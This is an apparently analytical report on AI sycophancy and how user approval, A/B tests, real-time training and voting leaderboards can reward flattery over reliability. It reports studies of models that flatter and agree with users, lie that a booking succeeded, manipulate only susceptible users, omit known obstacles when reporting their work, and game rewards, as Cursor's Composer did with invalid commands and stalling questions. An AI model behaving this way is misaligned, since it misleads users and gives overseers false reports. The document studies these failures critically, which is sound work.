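The ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with people who had no chat. It also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer. The more sycophantic version left the gap between the groups about where it would have been without any chat, so the added sycophancy cancelled most of the benefit of advice. The researchers had expected the groups to end up further apart if sycophancy distorted decisions, and 82% of the 249 experts they surveyed predicted this.

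On five-point scales, participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later task, though this last difference could plausibly be chance. That choice took effect for a small random share of participants. All three effects are tiny. The model they used made a larger difference. They rated GPT-5.2 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o and asked to keep it about 5 percentage points more often.

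Participants may have given the more sycophantic version lower ratings because they noticed that it helped less, not because they disliked flattery. It mentioned fewer objective facts and gave the right answer less often on tasks that had one. If participants were responding to this, their approval tracked reliability, though weakly.

*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), a smaller and older experiment, found a much stronger reaction. Carro gave 100 people three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Half used standard ChatGPT, and half used a version built to agree with their guesses. Everyone had to consult the chatbot on the first question but could ignore it on the other two. Of the 50 people using standard ChatGPT, 47 consulted it and followed its answer all three times, compared with 29 of the 50 using the agreeable version.

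Carro revealed the right answers to half of each group as they went along. Among users of the agreeable version, reported trust fell significantly only in the half that saw the answers. In the other half, 16 users followed the chatbot every time, but 15 of them later said that its responses were not reliable or accurate, mostly because it kept agreeing with them. A deployment test based on usage would have counted all 16 as satisfied.

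These results show that users can reject a crudely flattering chatbot, but not how they would treat a subtle one. Carro acknowledged that the agreement was highly exaggerated. The study also excluded 41% of participants, partly because the custom chatbot sometimes failed to follow its instructions and gave accurate answers.

People don't always prefer the most helpful adviser, even when they learn the right answers. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge 40 factual claims, with optional advice in eight styles. Participants learned after each claim whether they had been right. Their favourite style surrounded the relevant fact with related but distracting details and did not reliably improve their accuracy. Plain statements of the key evidence and step-by-step explanations that led to a conclusion both helped considerably but ranked in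 the middle. People mostly said they wanted advice that was short and quick to use, and disliked advisers that asked them questions.

None of the eight styles was designed to flatter, so agreement can't explain that gap between preference and accuracy. Part of the difference may come from the claims themselves, because each style had its own five. Still, people seem to approve less of an adviser that makes them work, even when their pride isn't at stake.

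### Flattery that users notice

Users respond differently to praise than to agreement. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied the two separately in an experiment where 224 people discussed self-driving cars with an AI. The AI either adopted the participant's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and it either praised the participant or used a neutral, professional tone. Participants then rated how authentic it seemed on a seven-point scale.

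| | Adopted the user's opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the user | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

An assistant that both praised and agreed seemed the least authentic. Twenty-six participants who used it expressed scepticism in their comments, and one compared it to a "yes man". Agreement in a neutral tone seemed the most authentic. One participant who received it thought the AI had agreed because he was making good points, but it was instructed to agree with everyone.

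Sun and Wang used a statistical model to link authenticity to trust. In that model, agreement reduced trust when it came with praise and increased trust when it did not. These estimates are indirect and based on small differences. Separately, praise made the AI feel more like a person, which was associated with higher trust.

Cheng and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern. They varied whether a reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. The style made no significant difference to how much agreement raised quality ratings or intentions to return, but agreement raised trust in the adviser's integrity less when the reply was warm. Participants often described the sycophantic advisers as "objective" or "fair".

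Users who distrust flattery they notice could still be misled by an assistant that agrees with them without complimenting them. If developers remove the compliments that annoy people but keep the agreement, approval can rise even though the assistant corrects users no more often.

Some users test whether a chatbot is just agreeing with them, which gives them information that ordinary use does not. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied posts and comments written in the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. One user proposed bad business ideas to see whether the chatbot would object, and reported that it supported all of them. Others asked a rival product the same question, reworded the question, or pretended to be someone else.

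Some users who noticed sycophancy didn't object to it, and some people who were isolated or dealing with trauma deliberately sought affirmation. Noshin and colleagues searched for posts about flattery and similar topics, so their data can't be used to estimate what share of users ever notice sycophancy.

### How users could correct for flattery

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* suggests why sycophantic advice brought people together: users may expect it to be slanted and adjust for that. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the idea.

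Suppose one person is leaning towards putting $80 of every $100 into shares, and another towards $20. The AI's best estimate is $50 for both, but it shifts its advice $10 towards what each user already thinks, so it recommends $60 to the first and $40 to the second. If both know about the shift, they can work out that the AI's estimate is $50. If the AI starts shifting its advice by $25 and they still allow for only $10, they will infer estimates of $65 and $35. Flattery therefore has the most influence when there is more of it than users expect, as there was in the more sycophantic version of the chatbot.

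But users can also end up closer together without correcting for the slant. In the example, two people who started $60 apart and took the first recommendations at face value would end up $20 apart. Convergence shows that slanted advice can contain useful information, but it doesn't prove that users recognize the slant.

The more direct evidence is that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, as they would if experience had taught them to expect flattery. But frequent users also found the conversations considerably more useful, so they may instead have converged more because they followed the advice more closely.

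Users who correct for flattery also can't recover information that the assistant never gave. Suppose a user is right half the time, and an assistant agrees with 95% of the user's right statements and 40% of the wrong ones. When the assistant agrees, the user has a 70% chance of being right. If the assistant instead agrees with 90% of wrong statements, the chance is only 51%, and even a user who knows these rates exactly learns almost nothing from its agreement. The persona that gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure was close to this second case.

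Users plausibly discount flattery on average when making practical decisions, but the evidence is indirect. They seem less likely to do so in arguments about politics or personal conflicts, where participants mistook agreement for objectivity.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the experiments compared. The table starts with comparisons in which one assistant agreed with users less than current products do, and ends with those in which one agreed more.

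| Experiment | Less agreeable assistant | More agreeable assistant | Which users favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproved of the user's behaviour | Endorsed it about as often as products do | More agreeable |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Impartial, or challenged the user | Actively affirmed the user | More agreeable |
| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | Put accuracy before agreement | Had no special instructions | More agreeable |
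| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | Had no special instructions | Mildly or strongly sycophantic | No significant difference |
| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Imitated ordinary products | Supported the user's leaning more | Less agreeable, by a little |
| Carro | Standard ChatGPT | Agreed with any guess | Less agreeable, by a lot |

Ordinary models are already sycophantic, so an unprompted model isn't a neutral standard. To make their assistant neutral, Ibrahim and colleagues needed a second step in which a model rewrote each reply to remove affirming language. An experiment that uses an ordinary product as its control tests whether people want more agreement than they already get, while one that uses a neutral or critical assistant tests whether they would accept less.

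The subject matters too. Someone who wants a tax estimate loses money if the assistant agrees with a wrong guess, while someone describing a quarrel may want comfort as well as a judgment about who was right. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that participants were more willing to consult the AI on tasks with right answers than on moral ones. But its results don't show how much of this difference is due to the subject, because the experiments on personal conflicts also used less agreeable alternatives.

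Differences in how researchers measured preference explain less. Sycophantic assistants did well with personal problems whether participants rated a single reply, chose between three assistants or used one for three weeks. In Carro's experiment, however, people continued to follow an assistant they said they distrusted, so usage and ratings can conflict.

Tone could explain the objective persona's low ratings, but not the choices of the 500 people who compared three assistants with the same instructions on tone. Agreement itself evidently matters to many people who want personal advice, though it is still unclear whether it matters for other uses. In Sun and Wang's experiment, an assistant that praised users while presenting both sides seemed nearly as authentic as the one that quietly agreed, and several participants liked having their opinion acknowledged before hearing another. An assistant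 that corrects people kindly might therefore lose little approval.

### Whether users have a preferred level of agreement

Users may like some agreement, and current models may already provide about as much as they want, which would fit most of these results. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* suggests this possibility and calls that level of agreement the users' "bliss point".

If approval peaks at the present level of agreeableness, users should dislike a reduction. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* supports this, since its objective persona was the only one that participants marked down. The personal-advice experiments are consistent with it, although their less agreeable assistants differed more from ordinary products. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* didn't test a less sycophantic chatbot, so its data cover only one side of the supposed peak.

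If this reading is right, users should also gain nothing from an increase in sycophancy. The last three rows of the table support this for policy discussions, practical decisions and factual questions. The reading is untested for personal conflicts, where the demand for agreement seems strongest, because none of the experiments on them compared an ordinary product with a more sycophantic one.

Finally, if developers follow users' preferences, they should have stopped making their models more sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* sent 60 opening messages from its tasks to 102 other models from 17 companies, including leading products of September 2026. Every model, on average, raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. Sycophancy had not changed significantly since 2024, and all 102 models were less sycophantic than the version that participants had rated lower.

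A flat trend could have other causes. After public criticism, developers may be working to reduce sycophancy that users would choose. They may also train their models in similar ways and so get similar results. The test measured only first replies to messages about economic decisions, so it would have missed a model that gave in to users later in a conversation or flattered them about their relationships.

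The preferred level of agreeableness is also an average. Of the 500 people who compared three assistants, 45.4% chose the neutral or the challenging one. A product that adapted to each user could become more agreeable with those who reward agreement and franker with the rest, with little change in its average agreeableness. The preferred level may also shift if people get used to how their assistant behaves.

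This interpretation is a reasonable summary of the evidence on practical and factual tasks, which comes from thousands of conversations, but it is a guess for personal advice.

### What approval would do at a gate

Suppose an assistant is already as agreeable as users prefer, and the company tests two changes to it. The first makes the assistant correct users more often. Approval falls, so the company drops the change. The second makes the assistant agree more often. Approval stays the same or falls slightly, so the company has no reason to adopt that change either. User approval then gives the company a reason to keep the assistant sycophantic, but not to make it more so.

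Sycophancy can reduce accuracy even if it doesn't increase from one release to the next. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, the baseline was 22 percentage points less accurate under pressure than the objective persona. Each release could be more capable than the last and still correct its users less often than it could have.

The penalty for disagreeing is also easier to detect than the penalty for agreeing too much. About 50 people per persona were enough to reveal the first. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, excessive agreement lowered the share of users who wanted the same chatbot again by 1.5 points, from about 65%. An A/B test would need about 16,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size. The two changes were not equally large, so the comparison is rough, but a pilot with a few hundred staff could easily lead an organization to reject a franker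 assistant and accept a more sycophantic one.

Sycophancy can increase for reasons other than deployment decisions. RLHF can amplify a slight bias towards agreement in raters' judgements, and if users are nearly indifferent to the result, their approval won't reverse it. The level of sycophancy users prefer isn't a reliable upper limit in practice either, since the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew had done well in A/B tests.

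The risk that users will favour an agreeable assistant over an accurate one is greatest when they consult it about their own plans, opinions and conduct, because the users who approve it are also the people it would need to contradict. Staff who use an assistant to draft letters or calculate tax are closer to the participants who slightly preferred the less sycophantic chatbot, so their approval may even favour accuracy a little.

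## When live user feedback both trains a model and approves its release

A company with a live product can use its users' reactions first as a reward in training and then as a test the new version must pass. OpenAI did both in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. It later published a detailed account of how it had trained, tested and approved the update.

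### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains model updates on a combination of reward signals for whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published principles for its models, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

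OpenAI had a good reason to add this signal, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suggests how this could happen. People press thumbs-down when they are frustrated, but it is less clear who presses thumbs-up, and some of those users may be rewarding flattery. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these clicks, and that this reward was easier to raise than the others. He argues that training with several rewards optimizes the simplest one.

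The finished candidate then went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of maths, coding, conversation and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide | Good enough to proceed |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff's impressions from using the model | Some felt it was slightly off |
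| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users liked it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. The update had good scores, but some of OpenAI's testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI chose to launch it because users had responded well.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that engineers made many versions of the update and gave users the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. The clear winner was a version called HH. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily, which had become an important measure of success at the company.

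The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy.

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about its flattery. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

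The version OpenAI restored, called GG, was less sycophantic than the update it withdrew, but still sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates, which included GG. OpenAI did not roll back further because GG was better than earlier versions at maths, science and coding.

### Why the public disliked what testers had liked

The people who complained may have differed from those in the A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users, and a small random sample would contain few of them.

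They also had different information. Someone in an A/B test usually sees one answer to their own question and may enjoy hearing that their idea is brilliant. People who share their conversations online can see that the model tells everyone this. Some also deliberately test the model for flattery, as the user with the cereal cafe did. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives a related explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

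OpenAI judged the version it chose to be noticeably more sycophantic than the one it replaced, which is evidence of decline in one respect. The episode doesn't show that the update was less reliable overall. Lambert raises the possibility that it was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. The evidence also comes from a single release, although Altman's remark about earlier updates suggests that the problem had been building for longer.

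### Why the A/B test could not reveal the problem

OpenAI blamed its A/B tests for lacking the right signals. Its account also suggests a more basic fault, though the company has not said so. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to help train the model, then used the same kind of data to help judge it. If the model had learned in training to win approval without being right, the tests would have shown this as an improvement.

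Suppose 1,000 people each rate one conversation, and 100 of them hold a mistaken belief that comes up in it. Those 100 give a thumbs-up to half of the answers that correct the mistake and to 90% of the answers that agree with it.

| | Old version | More agreeable version | More capable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken users corrected | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Mistaken users told they are right | 20 | 80 | 20 |
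| Thumbs-up from mistaken users | 58 | 82 | 58 |
| Thumbs-up from the other 900 | 720 | 720 | 744 |
| Overall approval | 77.8% | 80.2% | 80.2% |

The second version misleads 60 more people than the first, while the third misleads no more people than the first and does better work for everyone else. An A/B test that records only approval would give the second and third versions the same score, and a larger test would measure that score more precisely without distinguishing between them.

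The test is still useful because it would catch answers that the reward model scores highly but users dislike. It doesn't protect a company when users themselves misjudge an answer.

Return visits were a partly separate check, because OpenAI has not said that it used them as a reward. An OpenAI spokesperson told the *Times* that the company tracks them because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". But a second measure helps only if the behaviour that inflated the first does not inflate it too, and flattery probably does inflate return visits, since it made people in experiments by Cheng and colleagues more inclined to return.

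Neither the offline evaluations nor the expert testers depended on users' approval. However, the evaluations did not cover sycophancy, and the testers, who were looking at the right behaviour, had no score to weigh against the other results. A test for sycophancy was feasible, since the *Times* reported that Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

OpenAI need not have wanted a flattering model to end up with one. Lambert wrote that a surprising number of respected people in AI believed the change was intentional, but he considered it a simple error in training and evaluation. He said the people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies were not thinking about user retention, but the *Times* account suggests that the people who chose between finished versions were. OpenAI could therefore have selected for flattery when it decided which version to release, even if nobody aimed for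 it in training.

### Whether behaviour can now block a launch

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to stop a launch. It had previously used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases. It said it would now block launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a version early.

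In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would help if people tire of flattery, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign of this over three weeks.

By July 2025 outsiders still could not tell whether OpenAI had made these changes. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently.

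The company has one firm rule that user approval cannot override. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. An internal group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide. But this rule covers dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity, which a sycophantic model may not have.

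OpenAI has since published more tests of everyday behaviour. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that October, introduced baseline results for mental health and emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on the chatbot). Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with a new model that September, reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in long simulated conversations about these subjects. In tests designed to provoke dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra and was ten times as likely not to disclose that its search tool was unavailable.

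The Astra card also describes "blocking alignment evaluations" that a model must go through before OpenAI's staff can use it widely. They are among the safeguards OpenAI introduced for models that can act on their own and have strong hacking abilities. The sections on hallucination and deception compare Astra with Sol but don't give a score that would stop a release. The chapters on safety, hallucination and alignment have no heading for sycophancy, although OpenAI may test for it under another name or without publishing the results.

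A worse result on honesty did not block OpenAI's next major release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarises OpenAI's finding that its two November models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The decline may have been small, or OpenAI may have thought that other improvements outweighed it. But leaving out an obstacle makes a system look more reliable than it is, so user approval is least likely to catch this kind of failure.

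OpenAI now also uses user feedback to build tests, which avoids part of the problem with using it to approve a release. It takes real conversations in which users reported a factual error and checks whether a new model repeats that error or makes another. The test therefore judges answers by whether they are true rather than whether users liked them. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol on this test. But the test starts from errors that users noticed, so it provides much less information about the ones they miss.

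### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, uses live feedback much faster. In Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company describes how it trains its coding model, Composer, on how people respond to it in their everyday work:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. It turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model.
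3. It runs the new version through a set of separate tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench.
4. If there are no significant regressions, it releases the new version and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor wants it short so that the model it trains is nearly the same as the one that produced the data. Otherwise, training is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

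In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model also responded 10.3% faster, which might itself have made users less dissatisfied.

These signals are probably better evidence of reliability than a thumbs-up, because a programmer can run the code, and code that doesn't work is unlikely to stay for long. But at present Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit, so an edit with a bug that appears three weeks later would still have counted as a success. The A/B test has the same weakness as OpenAI's, because the measures that improved resemble the ones Cursor trains on. We can't tell from the two percentages whether the gains come from better code or from bugs that are harder to notice.

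Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than simulated tests. A model that cheats on a simulated task gets a higher score, and nothing outside the test exposes it. Real users are trying to get something done and will object if it doesn't work, so each attempt to cheat works like a bug report. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

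That condition is hard to meet, and Composer twice found ways around it. Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid tool command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, so that the failure would not count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

The second case was subtler. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so the model could not lose points for code it had not written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Such questions are often useful, but nothing in the reward limited them, and the share of responses containing edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through its own monitoring and changed the reward.

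Both cases are evidence that a company can detect and correct this kind of behaviour in live use. They are weaker evidence that users expose it. Monitoring revealed the second problem, and Jackson and colleagues don't credit users' complaints with revealing the first. In both cases, the model also did visibly less work. A hidden fault in code that looks finished would be harder to find, whether through monitoring or complaints.

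Frequent releases can also hide a gradual decline. A new version every five hours would mean about 1,750 versions a year. If each were worse than the last by only a hundredth of a percentage point, no ordinary test would detect the change, but reliability would fall by 17.5 points over the year. A company that compares each version only with the one before could approve every one. Also comparing each version with a fixed older one would reveal the trend.

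The separate tests are still an important safeguard because they don't depend on whether users were pleased. OpenAI had separate tests too, but they missed sycophancy because none of them measured it.

### When only a few users are easy to please

A version that treats most people well can still harm a few, and that harm would not show up in the average result of an A/B test. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this risk in an early experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In four settings, they trained small language models on feedback from a second model, which played the users and rated the replies. They labelled conversations with especially high ratings as thumbs-up and those with especially low ratings as thumbs-down, trained on those labels, and repeated the process with the new version.

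| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Help with a booking | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To lie that it had succeeded, or talk them out of booking |
| Advice about a risky choice | Having enjoyed the risky option | To leave out its drawbacks |
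| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The main model had already undergone safety training and behaved well at first in almost every case, but the harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds.

At first, all the users rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only some users did, while the others preferred appropriate advice. Even when 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from background information about their character. It encouraged their harmful wishes and behaved properly with everyone else, because that got the most approval from both groups.

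Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the harmful behaviour. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored no worse on them than the original. Adding safety examples to the training data improved scores on such tests but did little to reduce the behaviour. In the booking setting, using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant then learned to discourage users from booking at all.

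Reading the model's reasoning was little help either. When the researchers let the model reason in private before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

Language models played all the users in the experiment, and Williams and colleagues acknowledged that the setting with risky choices was unrealistic. In the main version, background information made it fairly obvious which users were gullible, although they got similar results without that information. The largest model they trained, with 27 billion parameters, is now well behind current models. The study shows that training on approval can produce selective behaviour, but it did not measure how often this happens in real products.

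The GPT-4o episode came about six months later and provides some evidence from real users. Altman concluded that ChatGPT could cause serious problems for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. Without a comparison group, these cases can't show how many of the crises the chatbot caused.

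They also don't show that GPT-4o had learned to single people out. A model that flatters everyone equally would still do the most harm to those prone to delusions. But a model needs information about users to treat them differently, and ChatGPT's memory provides some. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Feedback from paid raters is safer in this respect, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

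Rare harm is also hard to find by sampling. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 users would have about a 50% chance of including no one with these signs, even though 560,000 of 800 million weekly users would have them.

### Replacing a model that people are attached to

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. That October, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. But some users said that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend.

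In mid-October, Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users could choose a personality for it, such as candid, quirky or friendly. The Decoder attributes the warmer tone to users who missed GPT-4o, many of whom had told the company so in a question-and-answer session on Reddit.

Protests against a model's withdrawal are a biased measure of its quality. People who disliked the model may already have left, and indifferent users have no reason to write in, so the company hears mostly from people who are attached to the model. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be 1.2 million people, enough to dominate a public discussion.

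The complaints may have been reasonable, though. Users were objecting to a loss of warmth, which they could judge well, and a warm assistant can still correct people. Letting users choose a personality could restore the tone they missed without the excessive agreement, but that depends on whether OpenAI tests each personality for sycophancy as well as popularity.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to side with users who wanted the old model back. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Daily return visits had also counted in HH's favour six months earlier.

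## Whether competition for users rewards reliability

Competitive pressure like that on OpenAI could also push companies to make their assistants more reliable, because an assistant that makes many mistakes may lose customers to a more accurate one. This works only if users can tell which assistant is more accurate. If they can't, competition rewards whatever other qualities they use to choose an assistant, and a developer who declines to provide those qualities loses customers.

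### How a voting leaderboard works

The best-known public contest between models is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models also use. A model gains more by beating a strong opponent than a weak one. On Arena's scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so

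chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

A lead of 25 points means winning about 54% of votes, and a lead of 100 means winning 64%.

Hiding the models' names keeps brand loyalty from affecting the vote, and seeing two answers can expose errors. If the answers give different dates for the same battle, the voter knows that at least one is wrong. But the voter may not look up the correct date, and the site counts a vote for an answer with the wrong date the same as any other vote.

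### Testing many versions in private

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests and 243 models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site. The study found that some developers had tested many unreleased versions of their models under false names and published only the score of the version they chose. Meta had tested 27 versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models.

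A version can come first out of 27 through luck or because voters prefer it. To show the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. With margins like these, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

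LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* (2025) estimates the effect of luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says the effect disappears as people vote on the released model. This answers the problem of luck well, because the new votes played no part in choosing the winner. Since September 2025, LMArena has marked scores from pre-release tests as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

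If voters really prefer one of the 27 versions, new votes will confirm its lead, whether they prefer it for its accuracy or its charm. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the operators wrote that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". Whether it is positive for reliability depends on how closely those preferences match reliability. As in the worked model, choosing from more candidates can increase apparent reliability faster than actual reliability.

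The Llama 4 release showed that a leaderboard score can belong to a different version of a model from the one users get. In April 2025, Meta's Maverick model rose to second place on Arena's leaderboard, but people who tried it were puzzled that it seemed worse than models ranked below it. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality", which was not the one it released. According to *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena now requires developers who list a model before its public release to confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. Arena still lets developers test several versions privately, and it gives them conversations from those tests to help them improve their models.

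Singh and colleagues also tested how much such data can help. They trained three copies of a small model, with conversations from the site making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. An AI judge then compared each copy's answers with those of a rival model on 500 difficult prompts from the site.

| Share of training data from the site | Wins against the rival model | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |
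|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while knowledge stayed about the same, which is evidence of divergence but little evidence of decline. LMArena objected that no human had judged these answers. Singh and colleagues had chosen the 500 prompts because results on them correlate at 98.6% with LMArena's rankings. But a correlation among existing models may weaken once developers train for the test, so the win rate in human votes might have risen less.

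### Correcting the votes

In 2024 the site's operators began correcting the ratings for style. The correction estimates how much length and formatting, such as headings and lists, raise an answer's chance of winning, and removes that effect. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two more corrections, made in May 2026 for contests that start in the middle of a conversation. In those contests, voters had favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to.

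Like the correction for appearance in the worked model, these corrections only work for qualities that someone can measure. Operators can easily count headings, but to correct for unearned certainty they would have to know which answers were wrong. A correction for length can also go too far if longer answers win partly because they contain more useful information.

Arena has begun to rank agents on their behaviour as well as on votes. One measure, steerability, originally recorded how often a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model got no credit for being right the first time and had more chances to score if it made more mistakes. In September 2026, Arena changed the measure so that needing fewer corrections counts in a model's favour. This is fairer, but a model can also avoid corrections by making mistakes that users miss. In October, Arena added an index that checks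 directly for some of these mistakes, such as an agent falsely reporting that it has finished a task.

### Whether popular models guess less

If voters dislike admissions of ignorance, models that guess should do well on Arena. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* makes it possible to check this. It asks models hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and calculates a "hallucination rate":

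wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals to answer)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right. The table compares it with the text ratings Arena (2026) published on 22 November. The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 come from Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

| Model | Place on Arena | Rating | Hallucination rate |
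|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1,527 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 1,520 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 1,507 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 1,502 | about 57% |

The last figure is calculated from the model's other results. Fable 5.2 answered 79% of questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answered 12% of all questions wrongly, out of the 21% it didn't get right.

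The two most popular models guess far less than the other two, so a model that readily admits ignorance can evidently still win votes. This doesn't show that voters reward such admissions, because the four models come from only two companies and voters may prefer Google's for other reasons. The ratings are also close. Carbon would beat Fable 5.2 in only about 54% of votes. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that is not in Arena's top ten, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%.

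A low hallucination rate is also only one part of reliability. Fable 5.2 got more questions right than any other model tested, but it gave wrong answers to 12% of all questions, compared with at most 4% for Argon. Someone who checks every answer might still prefer Fable 5.2, but Argon might be safer for users who can't check.

### Training models to win an audience

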